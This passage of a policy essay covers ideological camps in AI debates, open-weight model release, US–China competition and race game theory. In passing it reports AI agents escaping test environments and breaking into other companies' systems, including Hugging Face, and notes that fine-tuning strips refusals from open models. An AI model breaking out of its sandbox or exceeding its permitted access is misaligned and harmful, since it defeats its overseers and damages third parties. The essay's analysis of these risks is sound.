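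Good evidence supports the personal connections and some of the shared ideas. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he expected other developments to make the problem irrelevant. In 2023, Microsoft researchers who reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement that also asserted average differences in IQ between races. They later removed the reference.

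The genealogy is weaker as an explanation of why companies pursue AGI. Computer scientists set out to give machines general intelligence in the 1950s, decades before anyone called themselves an extropian or an effective altruist. Companies also have a commercial motive, because a machine with general intelligence could do any employee's job.

Critics accuse Gebru and Torres of arguing by guilt by association. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with bad ones. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Some critics are on the left, including James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who wrote an essay against the term and discussed alternatives to "bourgeois futurism" on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

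Torres has replied that someone who accepts one of the seven outlooks is not automatically a "TESCREAList". Globaia, which summarises the paper for a general audience, adds that many people who work on AI don't realise how close they are to these ideologies, and that the claim is about what drives the race to build AGI. This reply is fair to individuals, but it limits what the genealogy can prove, because Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's arguments about losing control of AI could be correct whatever the history of transhumanism.

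The TESCREAL label covers both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to ban it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's view that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Their hopes for the distant future may be that similar, but MIRI's proposed treaty would stop projects that Gebru and Torres also oppose. Calling potential allies heirs of the eugenicists makes it harder to form an alliance with them.

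Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. An engineer can test a translation program against its purpose, but nobody can list everything that a general system might do. This is a serious objection to AGI, and it does not depend on their claim that the pursuit of AGI has roots in eugenics. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, repeats much of the TESCREAL argument and calls the movement a "cult of AI", but she is willing to drop the acronym, which some of her peers in civil society find off-putting.

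### Slow harm and existential risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects egalitarian concerns with existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she distinguishes decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses in a crisis it could otherwise have survived. These harms include manipulation, insecure computers, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, and they make one another worse. O'Neill and colleagues describe one such interaction, in which misinformation from AI weakens institutions and leaves them less able to oversee AI.

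Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that each year brings a 10 percent chance of a serious shock, and that a healthy society has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing when one occurs. The risk of collapse is then 0.01 percent per year, or about 0.4 percent over forty years. Now suppose that the shocks stay equally frequent and severe, but accumulating harm makes society more likely to collapse when one occurs, doubling that chance every five years. By the fortieth year the annual risk exceeds 2 percent, and the risk over the whole period is about 16 percent.

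This result depends on the doubling. Societies also correct their failures. The Dutch benefits scandal, for example, brought down a government and led to compensation. If people correct failures as fast as new ones appear, the damage does not accumulate, but nobody has good measurements of whether they do. Survivors of a collapse might also rebuild, so someone could accept Kasirzadeh's account and still consider extinction a greater danger.

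Her distinction affects what regulators should monitor. They can concentrate on the most powerful models before release to prevent a sudden takeover, but to prevent gradual collapse they must also follow many weaker systems for years after release, including hiring and pricing software far below any compute threshold. These systems might not look dangerous when tested individually.

### Justice as an engineering requirement

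Engineers may object that egalitarian demands give them nothing definite to build. *Data Feminism for AI* (2024) discusses seven principles, including "challenge power" and "elevate emotion and embodiment", that were meant as practical guidelines for people who work with data. DAIR's 2024 booklet, *Towards truly community-centered research*, sets out its research philosophy in seven themes, such as community, accountability and redistribution. Each theme has questions for researchers, for example "Whose power does our work question?" DAIR prefers questions to rules because it expects its philosophy to keep changing, but a programmer cannot test software against a question like that.

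Equal treatment can be impossible to achieve in full. For example, a bank might use a model to reject loan applicants who are likely to default. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, one poorer than the other.

| | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
| **Would default** | 500 | 200 |
| **Would default, and the model rejects them** | 300 | 120 |
| **Would repay** | 500 | 800 |
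| **Would repay, but the model rejects them** | 100 | 40 |

In both groups, the model rejects 60 percent of the borrowers who would default, and 75 percent of its rejections are correct. But it wrongly rejects 20 percent of reliable borrowers in the poorer group and only 5 percent in the richer one.

This is a mathematical necessity. If *p* is the share of a group that would default, *c* the share of defaulters that the model catches and *v* the share of its rejections that are correct, then it wrongly rejects this share of reliable borrowers:

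*c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If two groups have the same *c* and *v* but different *p*, their shares of wrongful rejections must also differ, unless the model catches nobody or never wrongly rejects anyone. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, published results of this kind in 2016.

Egalitarians can use the theorem to support their case. Engineers have no technical reason to prefer one kind of equality, so someone has to make a political choice, and the applicants have at least as strong a claim to make it as the bank. Egalitarians can also ask why one group is poorer, an inequality that no adjustment to the model will change.

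Some of their demands have become standard practice. Gebru was among the researchers who proposed datasheets, which document how a dataset was made and what it is suitable for. She reported that by 2023 some of the most prominent conferences in the field required such documentation. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, points to the rigorous methods of risk assessment, an established field. According to the AI Now Institute, she distinguishes real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction. Risk assessment works best when engineers can specify what a system is for and where people will use it, so it suits a hiring program better than a general model that millions of people use for different purposes.

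### Who suffers most in a catastrophe

People who prioritize existential risk can appeal to egalitarian values. The poor usually have the least protection in a disaster. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a covid vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries. An AI-assisted pandemic would probably follow the same pattern. A 1 percent chance that it kills 100 million people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of a million people, so concern for the worst off could be a reason to prioritize preventing catastrophe.

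Gebru answered in 2023 that existential risks were "imagined" and that researchers should focus on real harm. That position is harder to defend now that AI agents have escaped test environments and entered other companies' systems, as Anthis and colleagues note, although such escapes are still very far from extinction. Egalitarians have a better answer, which is that survival depends partly on who controls the means of protection, as the vaccine figures show. A plan against catastrophe that ignores inequality will therefore leave many people exposed. Egalitarians also address large harms. In 2025, for example, AI Now published a report on how the demands of AI were undermining nuclear regulation.

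### The charge of fatalism

DAIR's booklet gives little support to Oldenburg and Papyshev's charge of fatalism. On its back cover, Gebru complains that people have come to believe AI is "both inevitable and beyond our control". She thinks that if researchers involve communities from the start, "we can get in front of these harms". One of the seven themes is imagination, and DAIR asks its researchers what they are assuming about the future. Elsewhere DAIR attributes harm to what people and corporations do, and they could presumably act differently. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds DAIR, also says in *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* that DAIR believes AI's harms are preventable.

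The charge has more force against AI Now. Brennan and colleagues call AI "an inherently centralizing technology", but also write that another AI is possible. If AI centralises power by its nature, public ownership would only move that power from a company to a ministry, and the only consistent remedy would be to refuse the technology. But if the cause is that a few companies own the chips and data, governments can break up those companies or share the resources. *Artificial Power* mostly supports this second explanation, since it blames the pursuit of ever larger models on the companies that profit from it and welcomes the antitrust cases against Google. Still, a government that took "inherently" literally would have no reason to pay for a public supercomputer.

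## Open release of model weights: one decision, three outlooks

Like public ownership, publishing a model's weights, or trained parameters, would loosen a few companies' hold on AI, but at lower cost. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without asking permission. Libertarians mostly defend this as freedom. Technocrats want the model to pass safety tests first. Egalitarians are divided, because open release frees people from dependence on large firms but can leave nobody accountable for harm the model causes.

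### What a developer releases

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code secret. Developers can choose among several degrees of openness. In the table, "fine-tuning" means further training on a smaller set of examples to change how a model behaves.

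| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Access through a website or programming interface** | Send requests and receive answers | Yes |
| **The same, with fine-tuning on the developer's servers** | Also adapt the model, within the developer's limits | Yes |
| **Weights, under a licence that forbids some uses** | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | No |
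| **Weights, training data and code** | Also check what the model learned from and repeat the training | No |

A licence offers little protection, since criminals can ignore it and the developer can't see what people do with their copies. Even restricting who gets the weights can fail. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

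In June 2026, the American Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide. Once a developer releases a model's weights, neither it nor anyone else can shut the model down this way. Websites can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work and people can pass them on. A technocrat might see the June shutdown as proof that developers can stop closed models in an emergency, while a libertarian might be alarmed that one official letter could take a tool away from every customer.

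Publishing a model's weights also weakens its built-in safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 that found this quick and easy. For this reason the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, avoids the term "open-source" for such models. Programmers can read open-source software to find a flaw and then publish a repair, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. Even if a repaired version is published, an attacker can keep using the old one.

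### Freedom to publish

Libertarians have defended the right to publish dangerous files before. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Supporters of an encryption program called PGP printed its source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and some judges accepted that source code was a form of speech. The comparison with weights is imperfect, because people can learn an idea by reading source code but not by reading a list of 500 billion numbers. But the principle that a government should punish misuse rather than restrict publication does not depend on whether weights count as speech. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), a law-and-economics critique, criticizes policymakers for concentrating on who may build, copy and distribute models.

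Libertarians also expect open models to keep markets competitive. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that open-source AI should spread freely, and his firm was one of 25 organisations that signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. The signatories argue that customers who run their own copy of a model cannot be locked into one provider, and that a handful of closed models would create "single points of failure". They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. An article from Brookings, an American think tank, adds that the maker of a closed model will build only a few specialised products around it, whereas anyone can build such products around an open model.

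Supporters of d/acc have a harder case to make for open release, because it gives so many people access to a dangerous model. They can favour it without contradicting themselves only if they expect defences to improve as fast as the threats do.

### Access without accountability

Much of the egalitarian case for release concerns who sets the rules. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may output, while people who have a model's weights can change its behaviour. They can improve its performance in a language the developer neglected, or run it inside a hospital without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers also need stable access, because companies regularly retire closed models and nobody can then repeat the studies that used them.

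Open weights also help outsiders look for discrimination. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial face-analysis programs without seeing inside them, but the companies could have blocked their access, which is impossible once a researcher has a copy of the weights. But the weights don't show what data workers earned or how much electricity the training used. To find out whether a model has amplified a bias in its training data, researchers also need the data, which most developers of open models do not publish.

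The egalitarian case against release is clearest for sexual images made without consent. People can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular woman and share the altered version, which may run on a laptop or phone. The victim may have nobody to hold responsible, because the developer no longer controls the model and the person who altered it may be anonymous. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the division of responsibility between developers and users of open models is unclear and lacks established norms.

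Release may also do less to disperse power than its defenders hope. It increases competition among companies that build products on models, but not in chipmaking or cloud computing, which a few firms dominate. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) reject the claim that open weights guarantee democratization, innovation and accountability. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically will exchange one dependency for another.

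An egalitarian's answer can therefore depend on which victim comes to mind. Egalitarians thinking of a public hospital that has to bargain with OpenAI will tend to favour release, while those thinking of a girl whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her will tend to oppose it.

### Release after testing

Technocrats would decide whether to release each model based on evidence about that model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a model's openness depends on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He opposed a ban but wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He added that the tests would work only if they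 were global, and that China might agree to them because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

An open model needs a harder test than a closed one because its developer can't block a danger discovered after release, as the developer of a closed model can. Testers therefore have to consider what an open model could do after other people have altered it. To test its gpt-oss models before publishing them in 2025, for example, OpenAI trained the larger one for biological and cyber misuse, and concluded that even this version fell short of the level of danger it classed as "high".

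Testing matters only if someone can stop the release of a model that fails. Opponents of restriction often say criminals would get the weights anyway. In Tech Policy Press, a supporter of mandatory review replies that people usually download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban could reach all of these companies.

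This reply is stronger for large models than for small ones. Beam, an open model that the American start-up Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 250 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Most people would have to rent computers to run it, though a determined buyer could get a big enough machine. Banning an image model that fits on a phone would achieve much less.

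### The marginal risk test

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make the debate more precise by asking about marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do. A model that explains how a virus spreads may sound alarming, but it adds little if an encyclopedia has the same explanation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out six steps for judging a given kind of misuse:

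1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to the use of AI to find flaws in software. Attackers had long had access to automatic tools for this, such as programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Defenders used the same tools, and language models were already making the tools more thorough. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically, and they judged the marginal risk to be low.

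Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images, finding the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a single automated account on Telegram, a messaging service, had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models let people without any skill make images of whomever they chose. Guardrails on closed models could prevent some of this, but anyone could get around those on open models.

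They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The biosecurity study, for instance, did not establish how much of the risk already existed, and two other studies had found that language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over using the internet. So in early 2024 the best evidence against open release concerned a harm that egalitarians emphasise, and the evidence for the catastrophes stressed by technocrats was weak.

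Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger. Whether weak evidence is grounds to release a model's weights or to wait depends on who has the burden of proof. The framework also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of and gives no way to weigh risks against benefits. Kapoor and colleagues chose not to consider scenarios in which AI takes control, so the framework offers little guidance to someone whose main fear is a takeover.

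### Why the answer changes as models improve

The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions look much less likely to hold after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents ran on closed models, but Uren expects open models to be capable of similar attacks before long. He cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that put the leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays that small, defenders will have only a few months to prepare after a closed model gains a new ability before anyone can use it without safeguards.

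The same attack also provided evidence for releasing model weights. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the AI companies could not tell whether the requests came from a defender or an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. They analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, without having to send sensitive data to anyone.

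Nvidia and the other signatories of the July letter generalise from cases like this. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. Amodei doubts this holds in every field. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Both could be right, because the marginal risk of one model may be low for hacking and high for biology.

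The result of the test also depends on what the new model is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), from a meeting of researchers and open-source advocates at Columbia University, mentions two possible baselines, closed models and older technology. A developer might prefer to compare its model with the open models that rivals have already published, which makes almost any release look harmless. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each makes misuse 10 percent more likely than the previous one did. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor would approve all ten, because no single release adds much risk, but misuse would end up about 2.6 times as likely as at the start.

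### A worked example

Marginal risk covers misuse, which is only part of the decision. The following example adds two other dangers. All its numbers are invented. Expected harm is a harm's probability multiplied by its size, in arbitrary units.

| | Size of harm | Chance if released | Expected harm if released | Chance if restricted | Expected harm if restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic misuse** | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 1% | 10 |
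| **Concentration of power** | 500 | 2% | 10 | 5% | 25 |
| **Everyday unequal harm** | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30% | 15 |
| **Total** | | | **50** | | **50** |

Releasing the weights makes misuse and everyday harm more likely, while restricting them makes it more likely that a few firms or officials gain too much power. With the numbers in the table, the two policies come out equal. Now suppose several people accept all of these numbers, but some care twice as much about certain harms.

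| What counts double | Release | Restriction | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | 70 | 60 | Restriction |
| **Concentration of power** | 60 | 75 | Release |
| **Everyday unequal harm** | 70 | 65 | Restriction |
| **Everyday harm and concentration** | 80 | 90 | Release |

A technocrat who worries most about misuse chooses restriction, while a libertarian who worries most about concentrated power chooses release. Egalitarians who worry mainly about everyday harm choose restriction, but those who worry equally about powerful companies choose release. If *m*, *c* and *e* are the weights someone gives to misuse, concentrated power and everyday harm, release is better whenever 15*c* > 10*m* + 5*e*.

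People with identical values can also disagree because they trust institutions to different degrees. Someone who trusts the regulator to restrict models without favouring large firms or abusing its power might put the chance of concentration under restriction at 2 percent instead of 5. With equal weights, the expected harm of restriction then falls to 35, while that of release stays at 50. Trust in institutions can therefore change the decision, just as values can. It can even override values, because at this level of trust restriction carries no extra risk of concentration, and the person will prefer it however much they fear concentrated power.

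Evidence can also change the result. If tests showed that release would raise the chance of misuse from 1 percent to only 1.5 percent, the total for release would fall to 45, and release would be the better option under equal weights. But it is very hard to measure a difference of half a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. When the best estimates are much less precise than that, people can easily decide according to their politics.

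### How companies and governments changed their minds

Supporters of openness came from both the left and the right in 2023. Creative Commons, Hugging Face, GitHub and other organisations urged EU legislators not to burden open developers with the AI Act's heavier duties, and the final law exempts open models from some of them. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement calling faith in tight proprietary control "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Andreessen and other investors and technologists wrote to President Biden that his executive order on AI could harm open-source developers. Opponents protested outside Meta's San Francisco office, demanding that it stop releasing weights.

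Biden's order had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published it in July 2024. The agency recommended no immediate restrictions. According to Longterm Wiki's *NTIA report on open-weight AI models*, officials proposed that the government collect data and evaluate risks and benefits before deciding whether to act. The method was technocratic, although libertarians could welcome the result.

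President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly and for a different reason. It left the release decision to developers and aimed to make American open models a global standard. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that Washington sees geostrategic value in them, but that the measures needed to reduce their risks remain largely unaddressed.

Companies' positions have been less stable. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a later judgement that a model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. If Meta kept its best models closed, a possibility the paper considers, national projects that build on its weights would need another supplier.

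OpenAI moved in the other direction. In 2019 it at first withheld the full GPT-2 model, citing the danger of misuse, and it kept its main language models closed for years after that. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. The company announced plans for an open model in March and released gpt-oss in August. A Lawfare podcast discussed the March plans partly as a response to China's use of open weights to create dependence abroad.

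Both companies changed their release policies as the market changed, which makes it hard to tell whether they acted on principle or out of commercial interest. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it could afford to give its models away, which could weaken rivals that sell access to theirs.

The debate became much sharper in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. One independent index ranked it third in the world and another ranked it second. Before Moonshot published the weights eleven days later, American officials accused the company of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. The Treasury Secretary said sanctions were possible. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the shock of Kimi K3 prompted the industry letter led by Nvidia.

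None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, as James observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Nvidia profits when more people run models of any kind, because running them takes chips. But OpenAI and Google, which still depend on selling closed models, joined within days. More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed, according to *Responsibility follows control*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

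Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this and argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. Uren mentions an unnamed source close to the administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. The source did not name the laboratories, so the claim is little evidence against any one of them, but it gives some support to the libertarian suspicion that established companies use safety to keep out cheaper rivals.

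In August the White House decided which models the government would ask to test before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the voluntary review would leave out open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the review applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that officials might examine an open model later if its abilities jumped. A technocrat would say that open models have the stronger case for testing before release, because a later examination cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

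### American measures against Chinese open models

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models now dominate worldwide use of open-weight models, according to the Centre for Future Generations. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on Chinese models. The investigators found that these models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track, and that no American open model matches them in price and performance. They recommended building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running.

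By October, the United States had not banned Chinese open models from general commercial use (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), but Congress was considering narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", including American software built on those models. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and several other Chinese companies. In mid-October the defence bill was still some way from becoming law, because the House had passed its version but the Senate had not yet passed its committee's text (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

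The Senate's draft also covers "derivative" models, which are made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging a restricted model, or by training a new one on its output. An American start-up that had adapted Qwen to read medical scans could not sell the result to a military hospital. This would restrict the freedom to build on other people's work, one of the main attractions of open weights, and cautious contractors might avoid Chinese models altogether. The rule would also be difficult to enforce. The signatories of the July letter admitted that modified versions are hard to trace, and a dishonest contractor might rename a Chinese model to hide its origin.

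Officials have also tried to reduce the supply of new models. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, the rule closes a loophole that let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on chips they could not legally buy. Meanwhile, American AI companies were making distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the rule and the barriers to distillation together threaten methods on which Chinese developers have long relied. Anthropic had recommended action on both chips and distillation as an alternative to banning open weights. If these measures work, there will still be fewer powerful open models, because Chinese companies supply most of them.

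China has also begun to supervise open release. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through a programming interface. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, days later, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The Chinese draft thus controls the transfer of weights and exempts online access, the opposite of the American approach, in which reviewers ask to see closed models but not American open ones.

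## Nationalist and populist visions

The White House exempted American open models from its safety review, and legislators tried to keep Chinese ones out of federal agencies. Both were judging models by their country of origin. Libertarian, technocratic and egalitarian principles don't explain that choice, because people could apply them in any country. Nationalists care which country controls AI and feel safe when their own is ahead, while populists care whether ordinary people or a small elite control it. Nationalists and populists can both borrow from the other three ideologies, which has led to some unexpected alliances in debates about AI.

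### Safety as staying ahead

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, President Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes it national policy to keep and extend American "dominance" in AI, with the stated aims of making the country safer and its economy more competitive and helping people to flourish. Officials had to review all agency actions under President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had already revoked, and undo any that obstructed the new policy. The word "safe" appears in the new order only where it cites the title of Biden's order. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the change as a move away from managing risk and towards competition and American leadership.

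American nationalists think a superintelligent system could be dangerous even if it works as intended, because it might faithfully obey the government in Beijing. MIRI worries instead about a system that obeys nobody, whoever builds it. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nationalists who share this view see the international inspectorate that many technocrats want as another foreign power.

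The order led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose full title begins "Winning the AI Race". The law firm Skadden (2025) noted that the plan has the federal government driving AI development through deregulation, permits, procurement and export controls. Libertarians would welcome the deregulation but have reason to dislike the government deciding where companies may sell. Oldenburg and Papyshev mention geopolitical advantage as one of the accelerationists' arguments against regulation. Nationalism and accelerationism are easy to confuse while a company and its government want the same thing, but they diverge over sales to Chinese customers. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved buyers in China if the American government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Supporters hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, while other nationalists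 thought any sale would help China catch up.

### China's plans

China's State Council set out its ambitions in the 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It wanted China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The planners presented AI as a new source of economic growth and a way to help with problems such as an ageing population. They also wanted it to help the state anticipate unrest, the aim that Bareis and Katzenbach noticed.

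Later plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first. In August 2025 the State Council set adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. If those targets reflect the leadership's priorities, the two governments may be competing for different goals, although some Chinese companies openly pursue artificial general intelligence.

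The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese regulation covers both. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to make its output reflect "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. These rules bar a chatbot from giving a frank account of the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, censorship that an American libertarian would see as a failure. But Chinese officials also worry about losing control of AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework warning that AI might seek power and compete with humans for control. A standards document is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe, but it counts against the common American assumption that only Western researchers take this danger seriously.

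### Two versions of the race

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. On an invented scale, a country scores 100 for safely arriving first, 20 for coming second and 80 if both hold back. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first, so each averages 60. Each cell lists the American score first.

| No danger of losing control | China holds back | China races |
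|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 80, 80 | 20, 100 |
| **United States races** | 100, 20 | 60, 60 |

America and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Racing gives America a payoff of 100 rather than 80 if China holds back, and 60 rather than 20 if China races. China's payoffs are the same, so both countries race and get 60, though each would get 80 if both held back.

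Now suppose a race may end in loss of control, which scores zero for everyone. Let the chance of this be 30 percent if one country races and 50 percent if both do, because competitors cut corners on safety. Multiplying the scores by the chance of avoiding loss of control gives a different game.

| Serious danger of losing control | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 80, 80 | 14, 70 |
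| **United States races** | 70, 14 | 30, 30 |

If China holds back, America now does better by holding back too (80) than by racing (70). If China races, America still does better by racing (30) than by holding back (14). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare if they doubt the others.

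The amount of trust required depends on the danger. If *t* is the probability that China holds back, America should hold back when

80*t* + 14(1 − *t*) > 70*t* + 30(1 − *t*)

which means that *t* must exceed about 62 percent. If the chances of disaster were 60 and 80 percent instead, *t* would need to exceed only 9 percent. Hostility has the opposite effect. Someone who thought that coming second to China was as bad as extinction would score it zero, and would need to be about 71 percent confident in the second table's version of the game.

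Much of the political disagreement is about which table describes the world. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used the race argument against the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence. He said that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did, and that many of the worst risks remain speculative (ITIF, 2026). Together the two claims describe a prisoner's dilemma. The first claim is a good argument against stopping alone even in a stag hunt, since America would get 14 instead of 30. But it is not an argument against an agreement for both countries to stop, which Sanders has urged Trump to seek with President Xi.

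A government can correctly see the danger and still race. If Chinese leaders believe the first table, they will race, and an American president who believes the second table will race in response. Each side therefore has an unusual reason to share evidence of danger with its rival.

The two games also call for different treaties. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains 20 points by cheating on a partner that holds back, so a treaty needs a penalty larger than that. In the stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat if it expects the other to comply, so inspections may provide enough reassurance. But inspectors need to be careful about what they reveal. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that the danger grew when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. A report that a rival is complying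 should calm a country, but it may tempt the country to take risks if it also reveals that the rival is just ahead.

Real governments choose repeatedly, and companies make many of the decisions for them. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish cheating in the next round. That helps with early, limited agreements, but not if the winner of the race becomes too powerful to punish.

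### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers accept that countries compete over AI but think a race would be a mistake. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect any state that sees a rival closing in on superintelligence to sabotage the rival's project. The state could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and the United States to make more of its own chips.

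A believable threat of sabotage lowers the score for racing alone, which is 100 in the first table. If it falls below 80, holding back becomes stable even between governments that see no danger of losing control. For this reason Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a secret American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which China would probably discover and attack.

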